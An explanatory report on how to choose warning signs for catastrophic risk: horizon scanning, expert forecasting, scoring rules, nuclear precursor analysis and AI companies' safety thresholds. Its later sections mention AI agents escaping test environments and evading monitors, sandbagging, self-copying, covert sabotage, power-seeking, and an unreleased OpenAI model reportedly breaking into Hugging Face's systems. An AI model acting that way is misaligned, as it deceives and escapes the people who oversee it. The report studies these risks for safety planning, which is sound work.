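Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, distinguish exploratory scanning from issue-centred scanning. Exploratory scanning is a broad search for the first signs of anything new, while issue-centred scanning looks for evidence that an already named issue is or isn't growing. Bengston, Mauno and Hujala (2024), in *Horizon Scanning*, add that a large project can begin with an exploratory phase and then follow the issues it finds. An AI safety team could use exploratory scanning to add to its hundred candidate signs, while watching the ten it chooses is closer to issue-centred scanning.

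Australia's government has used issue-centred scanning to protect the country's oyster farms. Software collects news and social media posts about pests and diseases, including some named in advance, and registered users pick out the important posts. Wintle and colleagues report that the system found a case of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further searches showed that other farms closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad. Australia then began decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

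### How 96 issues become 15

The annual conservation scan is exploratory, and its organisers started it because they had missed the environmental costs of biofuels. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall that conservationists had not discussed the possible costs, which became apparent only much later. William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, thought they could have seen the issue coming if they had been looking.

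The scan uses a version of the Delphi method, as WHO did for its disease list. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe the seventeenth round in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*. Its 26 participants were scientists, practitioners and policymakers. Each submitted two to five issues that were ideally new and largely unknown, but might affect conservation within five to ten years. They drew on their own research and consulted about 700 other people. They submitted 96 issues in total. The organisers ruled out six about current changes in funding and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 88.

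Each participant privately gave every issue a single score from 1 to 1,000 for its novelty and potential impact. The organisers converted each person's scores into ranks and kept the highest-ranked issues. They normally drop an issue if more than 55% of participants have already heard of it, though participants can argue for an exception. In this round, three issues were too familiar, and the group kept one issue by exception. The organisers also replaced one issue that raised ethical concerns and one that an earlier scan had covered. This left 35 issues for discussion.

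Before the workshop, each participant investigated four or five of the 35 issues, never their own. At the workshop, everyone scored each issue again right after the group discussed it. The 15 issues with the best median ranks formed the final list. They included the plastic cables that military drones leave behind, the effect of weight-loss drugs on demand for farmland, and the risks of building cells from mirror-image molecules.

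### What keeps one voice from dominating?

Private scoring means nobody has to disagree openly with a senior colleague. Wintle and colleagues explain that the organisers also hide who submitted each issue and usually ask non-experts to investigate it, because non-experts should have fewer preconceptions. The organisers convert scores to ranks so that someone who uses the whole scale doesn't have more influence than someone who scores everything between 400 and 600.

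The organisers switched from averages to medians to reduce bias further. Suppose five people rank an issue 10th, 12th, 14th, 15th and 80th. Its average rank is about 26, which could keep it off the list, but its median is 14. With medians, one person's extreme ranking has little effect, whether it is high or low. The organisers also randomly give each participant one of three lists, with the issues in different orders, to limit the effect of tiredness.

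A persuasive speaker can still change people's minds during the discussion, and the procedure can't correct a blind spot the whole group shares. Sutherland and Ockendon admit they have struggled to find participants who understand new technologies well. For the 2026 scan, Sutherland and colleagues report only that more than 10% of the people consulted came from outside Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. Groups also tend to drift towards important issues that everyone already knows, so the organisers ask participants which issues they have heard of.

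### The first list, ten years later

*Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) checked the 15 issues that the first scan identified in 2009. Five had become much more important, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones and similar devices to collect environmental data. Six had developed moderately, one had had little effect and three had not emerged. Changes in denitrifying bacteria, which turn nitrogen compounds in soil and water into gas, were among those that did not become more important.

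The reviewers wrote a short review of each topic, counted the scientific and news articles that mentioned it before and after 2009, and scored its change in importance using another Delphi-style process. Article counts are easy to check, but a rising count is weak evidence by itself because the scientific literature as a whole is growing. The scores can reflect actual effects, but they depend on the scorers' judgement.

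The reviewers also compared surveys of 12 conservation organisations from 2010 and 2018. In 2010 about three-quarters had not heard of microplastics as an issue, and more than half had not heard of synthetic meat. Those two successes are more impressive because the scanners were not just repeating what everyone in conservation already believed. By 2018 awareness of all 15 topics had risen, though the first survey may have introduced some organisations to them. The share of organisations working on a topic rose for nine topics and fell for six.

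The reviewers found little evidence across ten years of scans that participants' expertise was related to the topics they chose. This is somewhat reassuring, because a relationship should have appeared if specialists had simply promoted their own subjects. It does not show that the group searched every subject equally well. A technology may never be submitted if nobody on the panel, and nobody they consult, understands it.

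The sample is also small. If the picks were independent and each had a one-in-five chance of becoming a major issue, a list of 15 would still contain five or more major issues about 16% of the time. If the chance were one in two, it would contain five or fewer about 15% of the time. The method's true success rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere between one in five and one in two. Other researchers have nevertheless treated the result as firmer than it is. The review's summary described five topics that "appeared to have had" widespread effects, but *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* describes the same five as having become major global issues.

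### Later checks

Since then, the organisers have reviewed the list from a decade earlier each year, but less systematically. Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025*, describe their review of the 2015 list as a summary of issues "correctly identified as increasing in impact", so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

Even some of the successes are hard to grade. Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues write that electric cars far exceeded projections, because experts in 2015 thought that 2% of the world's passenger cars might be electric by 2020, while about 5% of cars sold in 2020 were. These figures may not be comparable, since the first is a share of all cars and the second is a share of new sales. When electric sales are rising quickly, the share of all cars that are electric is much lower than the share of new sales.

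The 2026 scan looked back at six of the 15 issues in *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2016* (Sutherland, Broad and colleagues). One was artificial superintelligence, which Sutherland and colleagues say has developed rapidly. But their evidence is about AI in general, such as software that identifies species. A broad entry is easier to get right, as with WHO's "Disease X".

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that the conservation scans identified microplastics, gene editing for invasive species and cultivated meat about six years before they attracted public attention. That is long enough to do research or change a law, but these are three well-known successes, and the typical lead time could be much shorter.

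### The issues nobody listed

The review's result resembles a positive predictive value, the share of flagged issues that turned out to matter. Five of the 15 listed issues became very important, or 11 if the moderately important ones count. The result doesn't measure the scan's sensitivity, the share of important issues it caught, because nobody counted the important issues missing from the list. Those five successes would be 10% of the total if 50 new issues became very important to conservation between 2009 and 2019, but half of it if only ten did.

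Wintle and colleagues accept that researchers need to study the missed issues. People who had not seen the lists could write down the developments that mattered most to conservation in a given decade. Someone else could then check how many of these developments the scans had included, and how early. Checking all the annual lists together would be fairest, since a scan in 2012 could include an issue that the first one missed.

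The rejected issues would provide another useful comparison. In the 2026 scan, participants scored 88 issues and left 73 off the final list. In 2035, outside experts could rate all 88 without knowing which ones the panel had chosen. If a third of the rejected issues had also become very important, the scoring and discussion would have added little to the original submissions.

The choice of outside experts matters because the people who run the scans have so far mostly judged their own work. Eight of the nine people who wrote the ten-year review were also among the 23 who wrote *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, 2010), which published the first list. They knew the topics well, but they may share a view of what is important, and they would be unlikely to notice an issue they had all overlooked for the same reason.

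Tests of automated scanning can instead leave out false alarms. Bengston and colleagues describe a data-mining system that its developers tried on three technologies that had already emerged. The system identified them early, but the test, like a history that covers only real attacks, can't show how many false alarms the system would raise. Bengston and colleagues also cite the widespread use of horizon scanning as a sign of its benefits, but the KGB's long use of its own warning list shows that organisations can keep using a method without good evidence that it works.

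The scan's rules cause some of its omissions. Because it rewards novelty, an obscure and unlikely threat can displace a familiar and probable one. The recent cuts to science and conservation funding, though important, were not among the 15 issues for 2025, and a year later the organisers excluded them because they were already happening and widely known. An AI safety team that copied these rules would leave out a model's score on a virology test if it was already widely known. The team could use such a scan to find new candidates, but it would need different criteria to choose its ten.

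### Preparation instead of prediction

The organisers have a reasonable reply to complaints about accuracy. In *A horizon scan of emerging global biological conservation issues for 2020*, Sutherland, Dias and colleagues write that they "do not aim to predict outcomes" but want to highlight issues that societies may need to respond to. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) also describes better preparedness as the purpose of scanning. According to *Preparation not prediction* (2026), Ansoff similarly put an organisation's readiness to detect and respond to change ahead of forecasting.

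An issue may never develop because people acted on the warning. The 2016 scan warned that melting ice could open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 then banned such fishing for at least 16 years. But Sutherland and colleagues say that nobody can determine whether listing an issue affected what happened to it, so we can't credit the scan with the agreement.

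The reply is a good defence against complaints about false alarms, because false alarms cost so little. Sutherland and Ockendon put the scan's annual budget at £9,000, or £600 for each published issue, which presumably excludes most of the participants' time. At that price, a list could be worthwhile even if only one of its 15 issues mattered, provided somebody used the warning. The reply is a much weaker defence against complaints about missed issues, since a scan can't help anyone prepare for something it leaves out.

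If a horizon scan is meant to help people prepare, evaluators should measure whether they did. An Antarctic project made preparation more likely by planning what would follow its scan. Seventy-five representatives cut about 1,000 scientific questions to 80, and a follow-up project then worked out what technology, transport and money researchers would need to answer them. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that the Antarctic work has directed funding and policy. By contrast, *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* found that relatively few review publications had focused on some of its questions in the decade after their selection, even though experts still considered those questions highly relevant.

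## Do scoring rules or full risk calculations choose better than expert judgement?

Grabo's analysts, WHO's disease committee and the conservation scanners all relied on judgement, but structured it to different degrees. A safety team choosing ten signs from a hundred has four options. It could ask an experienced engineer to pick them (unaided judgement), or have several people rate the candidates separately and then compare their ratings (structured group judgement). It could also score each candidate on a few criteria and add up the points (simple scoring), or model the paths to an accident and monitor the steps that contribute most of the risk (full calculation).

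No study seems to have used all four methods on the same candidate warning signs and then tracked which method chose best. Most of the evidence is about predicting events that are common enough to count, rather than about choosing what to monitor.

### How well do experts predict?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the best-known study of unaided experts as a book in 2005. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as wars between states and the growth of emerging economies (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position, and the expert divided ten points among them (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book).

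The experts barely beat a rule that gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. They did much better than undergraduates but worse than they would have by predicting that the recent past would continue. Neither long experience nor forecasting within their own specialism helped. Those who drew on many ideas and doubted grand theories did better than those who applied one big idea to everything.

The study may make experts look worse than they are. Tetlock and colleagues point out that it offered no public prizes for accuracy and that the experts took part anonymously. Collins adds that the three-way questions left out absurd outcomes, which any expert would have rejected but the equal-chance rule would have rated as likely as the others.

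Tetlock found that when events surprised experts, the more flexible ones changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and the more dogmatic ones by about 19%. At those rates, if a warning sign should raise the estimated probability of a failure from 10% to 40%, a flexible expert would raise it to about 28% and a dogmatic one to about 16%. A team that agrees today that a sign would be alarming may therefore find it less alarming when it appears.

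Professional analysts can do better. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports and found them very accurate, especially on easier questions and when senior analysts had made them. Most intelligence agencies don't track the accuracy of their forecasts, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), so few could show that their own are as accurate.

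### What groups add

From 2011 the US intelligence community ran a tournament in which five research teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. Each forecast's score was the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so a forecast of 0.7 for an event that occurred scored 0.09, and lower was better. Tetlock's team won, and Tetlock and colleagues report that its best method beat the simple average of forecasts from untrained people working alone by 60%. Choosing better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or trade in prediction markets each improved accuracy by roughly 10%. Better ways of combining the forecasts added another 35%.

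Part of that last gain came from pushing the group's average further from 50%, because people who each hold only some of the evidence tend to stay too close to it. This adjustment could be dangerous when forecasting catastrophes. Doubling the logarithm of the odds turns a forecast of 70% into 84%, but 2% into 0.04%. If the whole group has overlooked something, the adjustment makes its mistake worse.

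AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the organisers chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%. Skill at these questions may not carry over to rare events, and that would be hard to test. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. The first forecaster's estimates imply a 37% chance that none of them happens, and the second's imply about 90%, so seeing no disasters would favour the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1.

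### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters directly estimated the chances of various rare disasters, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar and the organisers report the median answers on AI.

| Outcome caused by AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
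| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| The same, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left), by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

Neither side changed its views much during four months of discussion, even though participants were offered money for persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because events were unlikely to embarrass them soon.

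The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates matters less than it seems for deciding whether to monitor at all. If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the median probability of mass death is about 1 in 610 a year for the experts and 1 in 3,600 for the superforecasters. The break-even probability in the earlier example, 1 in 1,250, lies between these, but that example assumed an avoidable loss of only $10 billion. With a tenth of humanity at stake, the break-even probability would be so low that both groups should want to monitor any reasonably sensitive sign.

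The wording of a question may matter more than who answers it. In a related survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude, according to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Experts are probably less affected by wording, but nobody had tested them at the time. A team that asks whether a failure is more likely than 1 in 1,250 should also ask whether it is more likely than 0.08%, and be wary of the judgement if the answers differ.

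By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
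| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they may count as little more than one result, which would favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. They also concern AI progress, so they don't show that the experts' 12% estimate for catastrophe is right. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both had been too optimistic about green technology. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or that trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's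 answers improved accuracy a lot, but it was still no more accurate than assuming that trends would continue.

The organisers also found no relationship between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so a company can't use short-term scores to decide whose fears to trust. The participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups expect the same things to happen in the next few years, seeing them happen won't settle who is right, so those indicators would make poor warning signs for that purpose.

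McCaslin and colleagues come closest to testing how to choose warning signs, but they measured how much forecasters expected to change their minds. When Tetlock studied experts, they changed their minds much less than they should have. There are also no outcomes yet to show whether the chosen signs come before a catastrophe.

### Structured techniques in intelligence

American intelligence agencies widely adopted structured analytic techniques after the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken intelligence on Iraq. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that the techniques had received little systematic evaluation.

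The best-known one, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, resembles Grabo's advice to compare each piece of evidence with several explanations. The analyst draws a grid with the hypotheses along the top and the evidence down the side, and rates each pair from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Only the negative ratings count towards the total. A hypothesis with four strong points in its favour and one strong point against it therefore ranks below one with almost no support and one mild point against it.

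In one experiment, 50 British intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a detained man came from each of four tribes. They knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language, were in each. Half had just learned the technique and used it. Their probabilities were off by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.21 for the analysts who worked however they liked and 0.33 for random answers. The difference between the two groups could have been chance, but there was no sign that the technique helped. In both groups, the probabilities for the four tribes added up to far more than one. Rescaling the answers to add up to one cut the error by 35%, and then averaging them across all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%.

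The technique did make analysts much better at judging which traits were informative. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the traits' real usefulness, against 0.17 for analysts who didn't use it, but their probabilities were no more accurate. A team choosing warning signs needs this kind of rating, so the grid may be worth using for that choice even if it is a poor way to reach a conclusion. Across six published experiments, the technique has shown little or no overall benefit. All of this evidence comes from artificial cases in which no hypothesis was very rare.

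Imagining scenarios in detail can make estimates worse. Tetlock asked some of his experts whether Canada would break up, then split the question into many scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. As Collins recounts, the probabilities of the scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the flexible experts who had otherwise forecast best. A safety team that writes a detailed scenario for every path to disaster will find new warning signs, but it shouldn't trust the probabilities it gives those scenarios.

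### Adding up points

The evidence for simple scoring is stronger. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared people's predictions with those of a rule that put all the facts on a common scale and gave them equal weight, adding or subtracting each one depending on whether it predicted a higher or lower outcome. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes. Statisticians estimated the fitted weights from part of the data and tested them on the rest.

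| What they predicted | People | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses by a formula | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

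Equal weights predicted better than the people in every row. The evidence is weaker than five rows suggest, because two rows concern the same students and the 0.19 comes from only 23 people. But Dawes reports that a search of 25 years of research found no study in which people's judgement beat a statistical rule given the same information.

His explanation is that experts are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features and rated overall severity. A statistical model that combined the recorded features predicted how long the patients lived, but the doctors' overall ratings did not. On this evidence, the safety team should ask its experts to propose signs and rate each one on each criterion, and should use a spreadsheet to add up the ratings.

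Equal weights do well partly because exact weights matter little. If two facts are unrelated, a score that counts the first double still has a correlation of 0.8 with one that counts the second double. WHO's committee also found that varying the weights on its disease criteria made little difference. Fitting weights also requires up to 15 or 20 cases for each fact, according to Dawes, so a team fitting weights to ten signs might need 200 cases, including enough catastrophes to learn from.

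Grabo, however, believed that ticking off a list never produces a warning. Both can be right, because equal weights work badly when a few signs matter far more than the rest. If only one of ten unrelated signs carries any information, the total of all ten has a correlation of just 0.32 with that sign, which is the score the team should use. Grabo's lists mixed routine activity with things that almost never happen in peacetime, while a student's grades and test scores are much closer in importance. Points are therefore safer for choosing signs than for deciding whether ten chosen signs amount to an emergency.

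Even when used to choose signs, a sum of scores can favour one that is almost impossible to observe, as the business consultancy's sample scores showed. Instead of setting minimum scores, one can define each extra point as a fixed multiple, such as three times the chance of noticing the sign. Adding points then has the same effect as multiplying the quantities they represent.

### When engineers could calculate

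Nuclear engineers had enough data to try a full risk calculation. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen, used event trees and fault trees to model two American power stations. It estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It also found that small leaks and interruptions to cooling contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a very large pipe, the accident that safety rules had focused on. The calculation therefore identified risks that expert judgement had underrated.

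On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. The operators were misled by the water level into thinking there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and its core was unharmed. On 28 March 1979 the same type of failure occurred at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor that was made by the same manufacturer and was running at nearly full power. The operators made the same mistake, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

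The 1977 event was an almost perfect precursor, and an engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, saw this without any calculation. In February 1978 the engineer warned colleagues that operators might cut off the emergency water again, with much worse results. The company had still not sent its customers new instructions when the accident happened. On Ikani's scale, this counts as a successful analysis followed by a failed process.

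The calculation had gaps. It dealt better with operators who forgot a step than with those who misunderstood the situation and throttled back a working safety system. Its accident rate may also have been too low. American commercial reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years by 1979, and at the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melting in that time was at most about 2.5%. An official review in 1978 had already concluded that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its results, but recommended using the study's methods to examine precursors.

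In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started a programme to calculate how likely reactor events were to lead to core damage. Its analysts take an event that has happened, mark whatever failed as failed, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. This is the conditional probability of core damage. If two independent safeguards remained, with failure rates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, it would be 1 in 1,000. The Commission counts an event as a precursor if the probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. For the first report, analysts screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and kept 169. A committee would have struggled to debate that many reports one by one. The method also gives a dull equipment fault the same weight as a frightening one if both leave the same protection in place.

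A full risk calculation can still overlook a danger that is not in the model. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Rust had been clogging air filters in the building for years, and inspectors had seen deposits of boric acid on the lid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had considered ordering a shutdown by the end of 2001 because of possible cracks in the lid's nozzles, but let the plant run until February, partly because of a risk estimate that did not include a corroded lid. The Commission's precursor programme later estimated the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. A person who asked why the filters kept filling with rust might have found the hole sooner.

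### Calculating AI risk

An AI company could use the same method for its own near misses. If an agent escapes from a test environment, the team can take the escape as given and ask which remaining safeguards would have had to fail for the agent to cause serious harm. The team then doesn't need to estimate how often agents escape, but it would still have to guess how often its monitoring fails to catch an agent that is trying to evade it.

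The nine cyberattack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* are among the most detailed recent attempts at a full risk calculation. They estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. The baseline comes from past cybercrime, but a Delphi panel and language models playing the role of experts use judgement to translate test scores into changes from that baseline.

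Splitting a path into steps can help even when every number is a judgement, as an older and simpler calculation shows. Hadshar gives the figures that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used to estimate the chance that AI systems would seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070. He judged that it will become possible and affordable to build capable systems that can plan (65%), that people will have strong incentives to build and use them (80%), that it will be much harder to build systems that avoid seeking power than attractive ones that don't (40%), and that some systems in use will then cause damage on that scale (65%). Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying the four figures gives about 14%.

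Certainty that the third claim is true would raise the estimate to 34%, compared with 21% for the first or fourth and 17% for the second. If any of the four were false, disaster could not happen by this route. On Carlsmith's numbers, the most useful signs are therefore those that show how hard it is to build a capable system that does not seek power. Someone who thought the third claim 80% likely would learn more from signs about the first or fourth. A team could use the nine cyberattack models to compare the steps of an attack in a similar way, and then use that comparison to question a list of warning signs made up entirely of test scores for one step.

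## Which signals do AI companies and regulators watch, and how were they chosen?

The leading AI companies mainly watch what their models can do. Researchers outside the companies have proposed lists of worrying behaviour and of traces that an uncontrolled AI system might leave. Lawmakers have decided which incidents companies must report. All these choices rest on judgement, but some people explain theirs much better than others.

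### What three companies watch

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds:

1. A model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
2. A model can replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
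3. People rely on a model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
4. Models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

Anthropic defines doubled speed as making two normal years' progress in one year. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, the overall gain is ninefold a year. Doubled speed would then mean an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold, because the gains from each year multiply. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much.

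Anthropic says it watches AI research in particular because the work suits models' current strengths, is easier to assess than research on energy or weapons, and could make all the other threats develop faster. This one signal therefore covers many paths to harm. However, no test of a single model can settle whether the pace of progress has doubled. In February 2026 Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

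For the fourth threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff or models, and systematically test its models' behaviour. It also plans to publish a report on the risks, with outside review. Crossing a threshold does not automatically stop any work. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the precautions are adequate. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone, because it fears that if a careful company paused, less careful ones would take the lead. It does promise to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

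For sabotage, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on an argument with eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong. For example, relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, or models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI's published criteria for choosing them require the risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability must meet all five. OpenAI also studies other dangers, including models that copy themselves,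 hide their abilities in tests or get around safeguards, but doesn't give them the same status because it considers the threats or the tests for them less well understood. Requiring risks to be measurable leaves out several of the signs most relevant to loss of control, although a tripwire does need something to measure.

OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI defines one self-improvement threshold in numbers. It is met when AI delivers an advance as large as the step from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's earlier models, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Waiting to confirm the pace leaves less time to respond, because three months at five times the 2024 speed would bring 15 months of progress at the old rate.

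Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes "critical capability levels" in similar areas and adds harmful manipulation. Its early-warning tests set an alert threshold low enough that the company should notice a model approaching a critical level before the next round of testing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the company called its levels for misaligned models exploratory and did not say how much of that risk it would accept.

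An early-warning test works only if the gap between the alert level and the danger level is larger than the progress models make between tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). If a company had set its alert at 30% and considered 70% dangerous, scores could have passed both levels between two tests three months apart.

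### Karnofsky's criteria for a tripwire

Companies published their first thresholds without explaining how they had arrived at them, as Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, pointed out. He did not blame them, since a company that waited for thorough research might wait for years. He proposed five criteria for choosing a capability as a tripwire:

- There is a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm.
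- Reducing the risk could require difficult precautions.
- Without those precautions, there is some real likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The description is clear enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

The criterion about difficult precautions is easy to overlook. If a company can remove a danger cheaply, it should do so straight away and use tripwires only for precautions that are expensive or take a long time to prepare.

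Karnofsky also wanted each tripwire to have a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could realistically run. For biological weapons, it might test whether an AI model can guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task that is as difficult as making one. Limit evals are slow and expensive, so companies would mostly use cheaper tests that any model able to pass the limit eval would also pass. Failing a cheaper test is good evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability, but if the model passes, the company needs a harder test to find out whether it has the capability.

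He started with four areas that earlier efforts had covered and talked to company staff, government AI safety institutes and specialists. He and his collaborators then roughly estimated the damage each threat could do with and without strong precautions. This produced six candidates: advising a non-expert on a chemical or biological weapon, improving a state's weapons programme, improving a state's cyber operations, greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of software flaws, making professional persuasion much cheaper, and automating or greatly accelerating AI research. He thought the case that the threat could do very high damage was weaker for the two cyber candidates than for some of the others.

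Karnofsky explains his selection more fully than the companies did, although he did not publish the damage estimates. He started from areas that others had already chosen, so he was unlikely to find a danger they had all missed. Like other capability thresholds, his tripwires would not reveal a model that is already misbehaving. His tripwire for AI research closely resembles Anthropic's current threshold, which can be met in the same two ways, by replacing the company's researchers or by dramatically accelerating progress.

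### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an internet forum, called this threshold extremely high and the High threshold vague. It also noted that models might greatly help human attackers well before they automated anything.

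Sixteen months after publishing the framework, OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical capability in its models. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) bases this conclusion on internal tests of a forthcoming model, Astra, and the opinions of experts. Treating "cannot rule out" as an alarm favours sensitivity over specificity, as WHO's four questions do.

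Almost four months later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute said the result supported the Critical rating for both models. The test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The result therefore supports the rating of what the models can do, but is weaker evidence of how often an attack on a defended company would succeed.

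OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and tightened limits on what its research systems could access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also began rewriting the framework, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had meanwhile broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, so it's hard to tell how much of this OpenAI would have done because of the rating alone. The rating did not keep Astra from the public for long, and by October an engineer had used it to decode a letter to one of Napoleon's generals, as AFP reported in *‘Mixed feelings’*.

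### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

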